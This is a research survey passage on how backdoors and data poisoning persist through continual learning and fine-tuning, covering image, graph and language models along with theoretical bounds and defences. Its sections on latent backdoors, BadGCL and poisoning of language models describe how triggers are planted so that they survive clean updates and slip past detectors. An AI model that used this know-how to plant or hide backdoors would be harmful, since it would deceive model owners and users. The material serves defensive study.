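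The success rates in the same paper suggest a slower decline. Averaged over the five tasks under LwF, they were 75%, 74% and 73%. Even if the weakest backdoor had worked every time after Task 1, its average over the other four tasks must have been at least

$$\frac{5 \times 73 - 100}{4} \approx 66\%$$

How strong a backdoor that score indicates depends on which images the researchers counted. Each task has two classes, so if they included images already in the attacker's chosen class, a model unaffected by the trigger would still score about 50%.

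Backdoors also fade when a model's owner updates it by ordinary fine-tuning, without any continual learning method. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) trained a small image classifier, ResNet-9, on half of MNIST or CIFAR-10, with a trigger on 10% of the images, until the backdoor worked at least 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned it 15 times on clean data, rotating the digits by another 4 degrees or shifting the colors of the photographs a little more each time. Accuracy on ordinary images held steady, but all three backdoors they tried worked less often.

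The table compares these designs with the earlier ones. In all of them the attacker controls only data.

| Study | When the poison arrives | Clean updates afterwards | Data | Method | Backdoor at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umer and Polikar | Task 5, or Tasks 2 to 5 | 0 | Rotated digits | EWC | Almost fully effective |
| Zhong and colleagues | Task 1 | 9 | Permuted digits | EWC | Almost fully effective |
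| Li, Bhagoji and colleagues | Initial training or first update | 14 or 15 | Digits and photographs | Fine-tuning | Faded |
| Guo and colleagues | Task 1 | 4 | Photographs | LwF | Weakened |

Umer and Polikar's results don't conflict with the later ones, because they didn't train the model on clean data after the poison. Zhong and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the idea that backdoors fade, since their backdoor lasted through nine clean tasks. But Guo and colleagues tested the standard backdoors only with LwF and generative replay, not with EWC, the method used in most of the early work that claimed retention.

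### Why clean training weakens some backdoors and not others

Clean data contain no trigger, so a backdoor fades only when training on later tasks happens to change the parameters it depends on. Ordinary skills fade in the same way, but a method that protects them may or may not protect the backdoor.

EWC's penalty also protects the response to a trigger learned in Task 1, whereas LwF only preserves the network's old outputs on the new task's images. If none of those images contains the trigger, the response to it can change without any direct penalty, even if the model still performs well on ordinary images. This would explain why the backdoor lasted in the EWC study and weakened in the LwF study, although the two studies also used different data and networks.

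The type of image may also affect whether a planted error survives. In a fully connected network, training on clean digits whose pixels haven't been shuffled hardly changes the first-layer weights that respond to a trigger in the black corners. Photographs have content across the whole image, and a convolutional network such as ResNet-18 applies the same weights at every position, so training on later tasks keeps changing the weights that respond to the trigger.

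Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BadGCL*, provide a useful way to express the general condition for survival. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ be the loss on ordinary Task 1 inputs, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}$ be the loss for giving the attacker's label to triggered inputs. The gap between them is $\Phi$, so

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \Phi$$

A continual learning method tries to keep the first term on the right low. If it succeeds, the backdoor survives as long as the gap stays small too. A small change in the parameters, $\Delta\theta$, changes the gap by approximately

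$$\Delta\Phi \approx (g_{\text{backdoor}} - g_{\text{clean}})\cdot\Delta\theta$$

where $g_{\text{backdoor}}$ and $g_{\text{clean}}$ are the gradients of the two losses. An attacker can keep this product small by storing the backdoor in parameters that later training hardly changes, as Guo and colleagues did. The attacker can also design a backdoor whose loss responds to each update much as the clean loss does, which is the idea behind BadGCL.

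Replaying clean examples of an old task can help preserve a backdoor if the task and the backdoor rely on the same parameters. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a language-model test in which the backdoor's success rate was 67% without this replay and 100% with it.

### Parameters that later tasks leave alone

Guo and colleagues measured how far the parameters of a network with three hidden layers move between consecutive tasks on split MNIST. The average change was 3.93 under EWC and 9.52 under A-GEM, a replay method that adjusts updates so that they don't raise the loss on stored examples. The difference is not surprising, because of the two methods only EWC penalizes movement. The figures are useful only for comparison. The formula also sums the changes before measuring their size, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

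These averages hide large differences within a network. The researchers next trained ResNet-18 on split CIFAR-10 with A-GEM and picked out 200 units that were important for Task 1, using the same Fisher measure as EWC. Over the next four tasks, the weights of these units changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 units chosen at random. (An appendix figure gives 0.30 and 0.90 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.)

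Since A-GEM has no penalty on parameter changes, something else must have kept the important units stable. The paper attributes this to different tasks relying mostly on different units. By its measure, no two tasks shared more than 6.4% of their important units. If later tasks make little use of the units that hold an error, training on those tasks should change those units little.

To test this explanation more directly, the researchers planted a backdoor during Task 1, either in the stable units or in randomly chosen ones, and repeated the training with twenty random seeds. The loss on triggered images stayed low through all five tasks when the backdoor was in the stable units, but rose sharply from Task 2 onwards when it was in the random ones. An attacker who only supplies pictures can't choose which units learn the trigger, which may be why the standard backdoors weakened.

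### Attackers who control the training

The two persistent attacks in the paper rely on much more than false data. In the blind task backdoor, the attacker alters the code that computes the training loss, perhaps in a public repository that the model's owner copies from. The altered code adds triggers to some images during training and rewards the model for predicting the attacker's label, while limiting the damage to earlier tasks. The attacker never sees the data, but the altered code runs during every task, so this attack provides little evidence about whether a backdoor survives clean training.

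The latent task backdoor is a better test of survival. The attacker controls the training of only one task and concentrates the backdoor in the units that matter most to that task. The remaining tasks use clean data and unaltered code. This could happen if an attacker published a pretrained model and other people continued to train it.

Guo and colleagues tested each attack on 36 combinations of six continual learning methods, two networks and three datasets, usually planting the backdoor in Task 1. The latent attack's success rate was 90% or more in 26 combinations. Its lowest rate was 82%, for context-dependent gating with ResNet-18 on split CIFAR-10. The blind attack's success rate exceeded 90% in 31 combinations and never fell below 85%.

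The latent attack worked about equally well on methods that penalize change and methods that replay old data. With the smaller network, it succeeded on average 90.6% of the time against the penalty methods and 90.7% against the replay methods, although the attackers spread the backdoor over more units for the replay methods. This fits the idea that an error's survival depends more on how much the units holding it change than on how much the whole network changes on average.

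Most of these streams had only five tasks, so the backdoor had to survive four clean updates. Permuted MNIST had ten tasks, and in a test on it with EWC, the attack's success fell by slightly less than 1.4 points per task on average, which would add up to about 12 points over nine clean tasks. A much longer stream could therefore weaken even this attack considerably.

The falling success of the three standard backdoors is a better guide than any of these rates to how long a backdoor would last if the attacker could only supply false pictures and couldn't change the loss or edit the weights.

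Lin and colleagues later found much lower success rates for the latent attack. They ran it on class-incremental split CIFAR-10 against five ordinary continual learning methods, all built on a frozen pretrained network, and success ranged from 9% to 25%. The rate against A-GEM, which both papers tested, was 20%, compared with 93% with ResNet-18 in the original experiments. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, success across the five methods ranged from 11% to 68%.

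These low rates probably have little to do with the backdoor fading, because Lin and colleagues poisoned 5% of every task, so the backdoor never had to survive training on a clean task. The model may never have learned the backdoor well, since the frozen network left the attacker few parameters to change and the methods made only one pass over the data. BadNets also did poorly under the same conditions, reaching 13% to 52% on CIFAR-10. Each result comes from a single training run. The comparison suggests the latent attack depends heavily on how much of the network the attacker can train.

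### One poisoned task followed by up to 34 clean ones

BadGCL is the longest test of persistence. It attacks graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as papers connected by citations, using information about each item and its neighbors. New items and classes arrive with each task. The trigger is a small group of artificial items linked to the item the attacker wants misclassified.

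Li, Zhao and colleagues used four datasets, split into streams of 20 to 35 tasks with two classes each. The early poisoning window was a single task, during which the attacker could poison a small share of the data and control the training. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and the continual learning method. The owner then trained on 19 to 34 clean tasks. The attacker optimized the trigger so that learning the backdoor pushed the parameters in a similar direction to learning the first task, and so that its effect stayed consistent from layer to layer.

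The table compares final success rates with those of eight older graph backdoors and two attacks designed for other kinds of models. Each range covers several datasets and two or three continual learning methods.

| Attack on the first task | Task-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Older graph backdoors | 46–69% | 3–7% |
| Latent task backdoor | 77–85% | 3–6% |
| P-Trojan, adapted from language models | 84–91% | 58–69% |
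| BadGCL | 95–100% | 94–100% |

BadGCL's success rate fell by at most about 6 points after the first task, and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within 3 points of an unpoisoned model's. When the researchers shuffled the order of the tasks on one dataset, the average success rate was still at least 93%. Against a fourth method, which freezes the shared network and learns a separate prompt for each task, BadGCL's success rate was 100% at the end of every stream. This result is direct evidence that isolating old knowledge can also preserve an old backdoor.

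The results for the competing attacks are harder to interpret. With two possible answers per task, a rate near 50% may mean that the trigger no longer works. In the class-incremental scenario, many of the poisoned models had also lost much of their ordinary accuracy. On a citation dataset, the latent attack left average accuracy at 39%, compared with 78% without poison. A model that has stopped choosing the first task's classes can't choose the attacker's label, which is one of them. It is odd that poisoning one task out of 35 would halve accuracy over the whole stream, so the researchers may not have adapted the older attacks well. The comparison could therefore exaggerate BadGCL's advantage, though the attack's persistence is still striking.

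Of BadGCL's two design goals, aligning the two gradients mattered more than keeping the trigger's effect consistent between layers. Without the consistency part, final success on the citation dataset fell by only 4 to 6 points, whereas Li, Zhao and colleagues report that persistence became weak without the alignment part. They also found that success rose again when the first task reappeared later in the stream. They call this a benign revisit but describe the returning task as the poisoned one, so it isn't clear whether the marked examples came back with it.

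### What makes a backdoor last longer

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues give the most detailed account of what affects a backdoor's survival when the attacker controls only data. They counted how many clean updates it took for a backdoor's success rate to fall to 50%. Backdoors planted during initial training usually lasted longer than those planted in a later update. Poisoning several updates generally made backdoors last longer, but not for every attack and dataset.

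As the poison rate rose from a low level, backdoor survival improved at first, then declined and eventually reached zero. This conflicts with the paper's theory, which predicts that fine-tuning takes longer to remove a backdoor when there is more poison. The theory assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point, so clean training converges to the same solution wherever it starts. A neural network has many good solutions, and some of them may keep the backdoor.

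More visible triggers lasted longer. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a mark that inspectors overlook and one that survives many updates. Umer and Polikar's faint frame, for example, might not last through many clean tasks.

Backdoors faded faster with larger changes in the data and with higher learning rates. When the learning rate was raised from 0.005 to 0.5, the backdoor did not survive a single update, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 60%. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and then lowered it during each update kept accuracy at 91% and usually disabled the backdoor after one update.

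That remedy may not work when new classes arrive in sequence. Every update in these experiments contained all ten classes, so clean examples could repair whatever the large steps damaged. In a class-incremental stream without stored examples, the same steps would probably make the model forget the old classes along with the backdoor.

A planted error is therefore most likely to fade when the attacker controls only data, the poisoning stops early, and many clean updates then change the parameters substantially. It is more likely to persist when the attacker controls the training itself, or when the continual learning method freezes or protects the parameters that hold the error. A model owner who chooses a method because it forgets little has less reason to expect a backdoor to fade.

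## What can be guaranteed when part of the stream is poisoned

Experiments have measured how well particular backdoors persist in particular networks. A guarantee has to cover every attack of a given kind, including attacks nobody has tried, so the proofs deal with much simpler learners.

The simplest is a running average. At each step the learner receives one number, which is an unknown true value plus random noise, and its estimate is the average of all the numbers so far. If an attacker adds $b$ to $K$ of the first $T$ numbers, the estimate shifts by

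$$\frac{Kb}{T}$$

Ten poisoned steps with $b = 5$ shift it by 0.05 after 1,000 steps and by 0.005 after 10,000. But if the attacker poisons 1% of all steps, $K$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the shift stays at 0.05.

The timing of the poisoned steps makes no difference here, because an average gives every step the same weight. Many learners instead use a constant step size $\eta$, which lets them follow a changing world:

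$$w_t = (1-\eta)\,w_{t-1} + \eta\,y_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the new number and $w_t$ is the estimate. With $\eta = 0.1$, a number that is too high by 5 raises the estimate by 0.5. This effect then shrinks by a tenth at every step, to about 0.17 after ten steps and 0.003 after fifty. Ten poisoned steps at the start of a stream of 1,000 therefore have no measurable effect on the final estimate, but ten at the end shift it by about 3.3, while they would shift the running average by 0.05. If the attacker instead poisons a random 1% of steps, the constant-step estimate is 0.05 too high on average, the same as the running average.

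### Moving the average while looking normal

In these examples, the attacker can make $b$ as large as they like. A filter that rejects unusual data would limit $b$, but if the filter also learns from the stream, the attacker can move the filter. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far the attacker can move it. The detector in the paper represents each web request as a point, computes the centre of the requests it has accepted, and flags any request more than a distance $r$ from the centre. An attacker who wants it to accept a malicious request sends harmless ones that lie just inside the boundary, on the side nearest the malicious one. Each harmless request pulls the centre and the boundary slightly towards the malicious one.

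Let $D$ be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii, after $i$ attack points against a detector that started with $n$ points. If the detector remembers everything,

$$D \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

If it keeps a fixed number of points and gives them equal weight, which amounts to a constant step size of $1/n$, then

$$D = \frac{i}{n}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, an attacker needs about 1,700 points to move the centre by one radius against full memory, and 1,000 against a fixed window. Moving it by five radii takes about 147,000 points against full memory and 5,000 against a fixed window. Full memory is much safer, but a detector that uses it can hardly adapt to legitimate changes in traffic, and adapting to those changes is the reason to keep updating it.

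These formulas assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. If the attacker sends only a share $\nu$, the poisoned points push the centre by $\nu/n$ per step on average, and the honest ones pull it back by $(1-\nu)D/n$. The two balance when

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can thus move the centre by only about 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. But once the centre has moved, the model may start to reject the honest requests that would pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that if the share of false alarms exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the owner restores a safe version and stops updating. With $\alpha = 0.5\%$, the cap rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

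The theory predicted attacks well on recorded web traffic. By its formula, an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on which of 20 exploits the detector was to accept. For one exploit with a threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. The exploits lay at most 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so a small shift in the boundary was enough for the detector to accept them. The cap also assumes that the average of the honest traffic stays fixed. If it drifts, the owner can't attribute all the movement to an attacker, and the formula no longer limits the total movement.

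### Step sizes, filters and attackers who adapt

A classifier learns from examples in much the same way, and the size of its steps again determines which examples matter. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) attacked simple linear classifiers on streams of 400 examples. Their attacker knew the whole stream and could alter a limited number of examples. When the attacker aimed to corrupt only the final classifier, it mostly altered examples near the end of the stream if the step size was constant or shrank slowly, and near the start if it shrank fast. Classifiers whose steps shrank fast were the most vulnerable.

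The running average's steps also shrink quickly, as $1/t$, but at exactly the rate that gives every example the same final weight. On MNIST, the fast schedule was $0.25/t$. Estimating an average with those steps would give the first of 400 numbers nearly 100 times as much weight as the last. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no classifier depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the classifiers from the recent half of the stream, though they didn't test this.

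Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, proved that a filter that only limits the overall size of each example is a weak defence, because an attacker who can insert examples anywhere in the stream can still steer the classifier towards any target. Getting ten times closer to the target takes only a fixed number of extra examples. Other filters can make a target unreachable, however much poison the attacker adds, if they exclude every example that pushes the classifier in the direction of that target. The attacker may still be able to do other damage. Filters that learn what normal data look like also need clean examples to start from.

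An attacker may also adapt to each update. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, give a way to bound the harm from an attacker who sees every state of the learner. Let $\theta$ be the current parameters, $\theta'$ the parameters after the next update, and $\ell$ the loss the attacker wants to raise. Choose any function $V$ of the parameters and find a number $C$ such that, for every $\theta$ and every poisoned example the attacker is allowed to use,

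$$\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[V(\theta')] - V(\theta) \le C$$

The long-run average loss then can't exceed $C$, because the $V$ terms from consecutive steps cancel when summed over the whole stream.

For example, let $\theta$ be the error of the constant-step estimate, use that error as the loss, and choose $V = \theta/\eta$. If the attacker poisons each step with probability $p$ and can raise a number by at most $b$, then $C = pb$, which is 0.05 for $p = 1\%$ and $b = 5$. An attacker who adapts to every update can't push the average error any higher than one who simply adds 5 each time. Finding a useful $V$ is harder for a more complicated learner. Bose and colleagues found one for averages and linear classifiers, and used the bounds to choose how much regularization or protective noise to add.

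### Attacker and defender as players in a game

Hu and Duan extend this kind of analysis to continual learners that train on whole tasks. Their learner chooses the parameters $w_t$ that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|w - w_{t-1}\|^2_{H_t}$$

The first term is the loss on the current task. The second is an EWC-style penalty, and the matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly it penalizes change in each direction. If each task is a single number and the loss is half the squared error, $H_t = t-1$ gives the running average, and a fixed $H_t$ gives a constant step size.

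At each task the defender chooses $H_t$ and the attacker alters the data. The attacker tries to raise the excess risk, and the defender tries to lower it. Excess risk is how much worse the model does than the best single model for all the tasks so far. In this theory, a defence succeeds if the excess risk approaches zero as tasks accumulate.

Attacks differ in three ways. An attack is frequent if it poisons a fixed share of the tasks, and infrequent if it poisons a fixed number however long the stream becomes. Its size, $M$, is the average squared change to a task's data. An attack is unbounded if $M$ grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks $T$, and bounded if $M$ grows more slowly or not at all. The changes may shift the data systematically or be noise that averages to zero.

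| Frequency | Size | Pattern | What Hu and Duan prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shift | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shift or noise | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shift or noise | Convergence, if the owner compares successive tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | Noise | Convergence, faster with a redesigned penalty |

### Why no penalty can remove a frequent shift

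To prove the first row, Hu and Duan use tasks that each contain one number, and an attacker who adds the same amount $\Delta$ to all of them. Let $w^*$ be the true value and $w_0$ the starting guess. After $T$ tasks, the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}[w_T - w^*] = \Delta + (w_0 - w^* - \Delta)\prod_{t=1}^{T} c_t, \qquad c_t = \frac{H_t}{1+H_t}$$

where $c_t$ is the share of the old estimate that the learner keeps at task $t$. If the product of these shares approaches zero, the learner forgets its starting guess and ends up wrong by $\Delta$. If it doesn't, the learner keeps part of a wrong starting guess even when nobody attacks. No sequence of penalties avoids both problems.

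Poisoning is hard to guard against because the same data could come from an honest source. Suppose that in one case the true value is 0 and an attacker adds 5 to it in every task, while in another the true value is 5 and there is no attacker. The learner receives the same numbers in both cases, so a method that learns the right answer when there is no attacker must learn the wrong one when there is. Replay wouldn't help in this extreme case, since the stored examples would come from the same stream. The owner needs outside information, such as a trusted source of clean data.

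The theorem is narrower than that argument. It shows that for some problems, no regularization-based method of this form can guarantee convergence. These methods may still converge on other streams, and the theorem doesn't cover replay or an owner with trusted data.

A failure to converge may also be tolerable. Poisoning 1% of the tasks makes a running average wrong by $0.01\Delta$, which an owner might accept if a filter kept $\Delta$ small. Kloft and Laskov's limit on a steady attack provides this weaker kind of guarantee, since it caps the error without removing it.

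Strong enough noise can prevent convergence even without any shift. Averaging $T$ independent errors divides their variance by $T$, so if the attacker makes the variance grow in proportion to $T$, the average's variance does not shrink and the estimate does not converge.

### Comparing each task with the one before

When attacks are rare, the owner can try to find the poisoned tasks and discard them. A large change in the model isn't enough evidence of poisoning, because a clean task that repairs the damage from an earlier poisoned one can also cause it. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification addresses this by combining two successive updates so that the effect of everything before them cancels out.

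The general formula uses large matrices, but with one number per task it reduces to

$$d_t = \left|\frac{w_t - w_{t-1}}{1-c_t} - \frac{c_{t-1}\,(w_{t-1} - w_{t-2})}{1-c_{t-1}}\right| = |y_t - y_{t-1}|$$

The score $d_t$ measures how much the two tasks differ on the right answer, regardless of the model's state beforehand. With several dimensions, it compares the tasks only in directions that both carry information about. If the score jumps, the owner can't tell from it which task was poisoned, so they restore the model from before both, often losing a clean task along with the poisoned one.

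Suppose the true value changes from 0 to 5 without any attack and stays there. The first task after the change sets off an alarm, and the owner discards that task and the one before it. The later tasks agree with one another, so the model learns the new value. This is sensible when the true value has changed, but a run of tasks that an attacker has shifted by 5 would produce the same scores. The model would train on most of the run, and the alarm at the end of the run would remove only the last poisoned task.

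In their proof, Hu and Duan consider what one poisoned task adds to the next score, but they don't discuss a second poisoned task that cancels that addition. The guarantee is therefore most convincing for poisoned tasks isolated from one another.

### Where the error bound comes from

With this check in place, Hu and Duan prove that the expected squared error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon T}$$

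where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks and $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable chance of any false alarm in the whole stream. The reasoning is easiest to follow with one number per task and honest noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

1. To keep the total chance of a false alarm below $\epsilon$ over $T$ tasks, the owner allows each task a chance of about $\epsilon/T$. If the noise can have any shape, this requires an alarm threshold of roughly $\sigma\sqrt{T/\epsilon}$.
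2. An attacker can therefore shift a task by about $\sigma\sqrt{T/\epsilon}$ without setting off the alarm.
3. Each task has a weight of about $1/T$ in the final estimate, so $K$ such shifts move it by about $K\sigma/\sqrt{\epsilon T}$.
4. Squaring this gives $K^2\sigma^2/(\epsilon T)$.

The attacks that escape notice can grow with the length of the stream, but only like its square root, so the averaging eventually wins.

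The bound may take a very long time to become small. With $\sigma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and ten poisoned tasks, the bound on the squared error after 1,000 tasks is about 2, compared with an error of 0.001 from honest noise alone. The bound would reach 0.01 only after 200,000 tasks. If extreme noise values are rare, as in a bell curve, the owner can use a much lower threshold that grows only slowly with $T$, which makes the guarantee more useful.

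The proof also assumes a linear model, squared loss, an attacker who alters only labels, and one true answer shared by all the tasks. Because the answer is shared, old skills never conflict with new ones, so the theory leaves out most of what makes continual learning hard.

Another condition is that a fixed share of the tasks must carry information about every direction in which the parameters can move. Unshuffled MNIST digits don't meet this condition because their corner pixels are always black.

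### Limiting how long an attack lasts

A different guarantee for rare attacks doesn't depend on detecting them. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) point out that attackers can often add as many false examples as they like but can't backdate them. Wang and Feizi therefore measure an attack by how long ago it began or how long it lasted. Their defence trains a separate model on each recent period and combines the models' predictions by vote.

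Suppose an owner keeps 24 models, each trained on a different month of data. Sixteen vote for the winning answer and eight for another. If the attack began within the last three months, it can have changed at most three models. Even if all three switched from the winner to the other answer, the winner would still lead by 13 to 11. This holds no matter how much poison the attacker added.

If each model trains on two months of data, an attack that lasted three months can affect four models, because the training periods overlap. The owner also needs reliable dates for the data. Wang and Feizi built a benchmark from 191,939 news headlines published over 71 months, in which a model must predict the categories of each month's headlines after training only on earlier ones.

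The protection comes from training a separate model on each month's data, which gives up much of the purpose of continual learning. If a class appears in only one month, only one of the 24 models can recognize it, and the other 23 will outvote it. The method therefore suits only streams in which the same classes keep recurring.

### Spreading out the effect of noise

If the attacker adds noise to every task, discarding suspicious tasks is useless because the owner would have no tasks left. For bounded noise without a shift, Hu and Duan change the penalty instead.

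Let $g_j$ be the amount of information a task carries about direction $j$. An attacker who can add noise with total variance $M$ does the most harm by putting all of it into the direction where the update is most sensitive. With an EWC-like penalty, this is eventually the direction with the smallest $g_j$, because a small amount of noise there looks like strong evidence. The new defence strengthens the penalty in the most sensitive directions until they are all equally sensitive, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over another.

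In a simplified setting, the error caused by the attack under the EWC-like penalty is at most about

$$\frac{M}{T \min_j g_j}$$

Under the new penalty, the corresponding bound for the protected directions, which also includes their ordinary noise, is

$$\frac{M + m\sigma^2}{T\left(\sum_j f_j \sqrt{g_j}\right)^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of protected directions and $f_j$ is the share of the remaining error that lies in direction $j$.

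In an example with two directions, one with $g = 1$ and the other with $g = 100$, an attack variance of 10 and an ordinary variance of 1, the first formula gives $10/T$. The second gives about $0.4/T$ if the remaining error is split evenly between the directions, but about $12/T$ if nearly all of it is in the weak direction, which removes the advantage. The theorem takes these shares as given and assumes that they stabilize over time, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Both bounds fall as $1/T$, so the new penalty can at best reduce the error by a constant factor.

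### What the experiments tested

Hu and Duan ran their main tests on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, dividing each dataset's 50,000 training images into 100 tasks of 500. For CIFAR-100, they froze a vision transformer, a large image network already trained on other pictures, and trained only a linear layer on top. This setup is close to the model in the theory. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network from scratch.

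In the test of rare attacks, the attacker shifted the data in 10 of the 100 tasks. The owner raised an alarm when the score exceeded 2.5 times its recent average, a practical rule that replaced the threshold from the proof. This rule caught all ten attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the defence stayed close to that of a model that was not attacked, but it was fairly stable even without the defence. An owner who watched only accuracy could therefore have missed attacks that were clearly visible in the scores.

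The attacks were not subtle, however. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 numbers the transformer produced for every training picture in a poisoned task. By the paper's measure of size, that is about 19,000 times the limit the researchers set in their test of frequent noise. The attack also alters the image features, but the convergence proof covers only altered labels. The experiment suggests that the score can work outside the theorem's conditions, but it doesn't show how well the score works against an attacker who stays just below the threshold.

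iCaRL's advantage over EWC under rare attacks did not carry over to frequent ones. When the attacker added carefully directed noise to every CIFAR-100 task, iCaRL did significantly worse than the regularization-based methods. Hu and Duan attribute this to the lack of a penalty in their version of iCaRL, which leaves the model free to follow the noise. Another likely reason is that the memory itself fills up with altered examples when every task is poisoned.

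The redesigned penalty slowed the loss of accuracy under the same noise. It also reduced error faster than EWC in a simulation with eight dimensions and ten tasks, averaged over 500 runs.

The researchers shuffled the images before dividing them into tasks, so each task was a random sample of all the classes, and the data changed very little from task to task apart from the poisoning. The detector therefore never had to accept a task that looked unusual because it contained legitimate new data. In a class-incremental stream, the same rule might discard the new classes the model is supposed to learn.

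## Language models and assistants that keep updating

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. After releasing the model, its owner can keep training it on newer web text, which researchers call continual pretraining. The owner can also fine-tune it on users' conversations or on how they rate its answers. Many assistants also save notes during one session and add them to the prompt in a later one, which changes the assistant without changing the model's parameters.

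Catastrophic forgetting comes from changes to the model's parameters, so it doesn't affect notes saved in an assistant's memory. A false note can mislead the assistant as much a year later as on the first day, if the system still retrieves it.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers in most of the image experiments measured poison as a share of a task or dataset. For planting a trigger in a language model, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main comparison, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

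The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents among the training texts, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size tested wrote gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text without it. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

This result concerns the number of poisoned documents an attack needs. Each model went through a single pretraining run with the poison spread throughout, so the result doesn't show what happens to a trigger when clean updates follow. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one would take more documents.

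Some of their smaller experiments more closely resemble training on a stream of data. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from copies saved about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all of the way through. In these experiments, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. At a constant learning rate, about four fully poisoned batches were enough to teach each copy this behavior, so four times as much clean training beforehand did not make the model more resistant. By contrast, the image classifiers that Zhong and colleagues attacked seemed to resist a trigger better on tasks they had already learned from clean data.

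Four batches contain about 4,100 documents, far more than 250. One reason may be that each batch produces only one update, however much poison it contains. When Souly and colleagues packed more poison into each batch, it took more poison in total to corrupt the model. They suspect that the number of separate updates matters too. If so, an attacker would do better to scatter poisoned documents through a long run. Like a clean replay memory, the clean text between them doesn't contradict the trigger. Pawlak and colleagues' supplier of blurred pictures, by contrast, benefited from having a task to itself.

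The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, 50 to 90 poisoned examples made the German trigger work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The researchers fitted a curve to these results:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. According to the curve, 80% success takes about 32 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 37 when it is 100,000. The measured numbers were higher, but in both cases the amount of clean data hardly matters. The learning rate matters much more. Raising it 16-fold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

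### What later clean training removes

Souly and colleagues also continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text. The German trigger worked almost every time at first, and its success rate then fell slowly. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the batches, but they could not explain the pattern. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first, but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

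In a separate test, they poisoned five batches near the end of pretraining, then trained on clean text for the remaining 1,000 or so steps. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. If that held throughout, going from 100 to 1,000 clean steps would lower the success rate only as much as going from 10 to 100.

Even 3,000 steps are only about 2% of Pythia's pretraining, so a long series of updates might still remove the backdoor. In the short run, however, clean training also helped the attacker. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean text soon corrected this but weakened the response to the real trigger only slowly, so an owner testing suspicious phrases would have been less likely to find the backdoor.

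Clean fine-tuning removed a backdoor much more thoroughly. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. When the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The clean examples were harmless instructions, so they didn't even show the model how to respond to a harmful request.

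Pythia's backdoor may have lasted longer because the model was trained on more poisoned documents, over 5,000 in the test near the end of pretraining, or because the two backdoors produced different behaviors. The experiments don't separate these possible causes. The amount of clean text doesn't explain the difference, since 3,000 steps of Pythia's pretraining use about 6 billion tokens.

In Llama, poisoned examples mostly failed to plant a backdoor when they came at the start of fine-tuning, but 100 or more at the end worked well. That advantage largely disappeared when the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, because the last examples then hardly changed the parameters. Very small doses were an exception, since 20 examples could plant a backdoor at the start but not at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, though they suspect that clean fine-tuning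 makes the behavior harder to learn.

Clean data that oppose the planted behavior work faster. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo on at least 100 German questions with English answers cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%, and similar training cut it almost to zero in Pythia. These examples stood in for safety training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. However, the researchers chose them knowing that the backdoor produced German, and an owner who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples as well.

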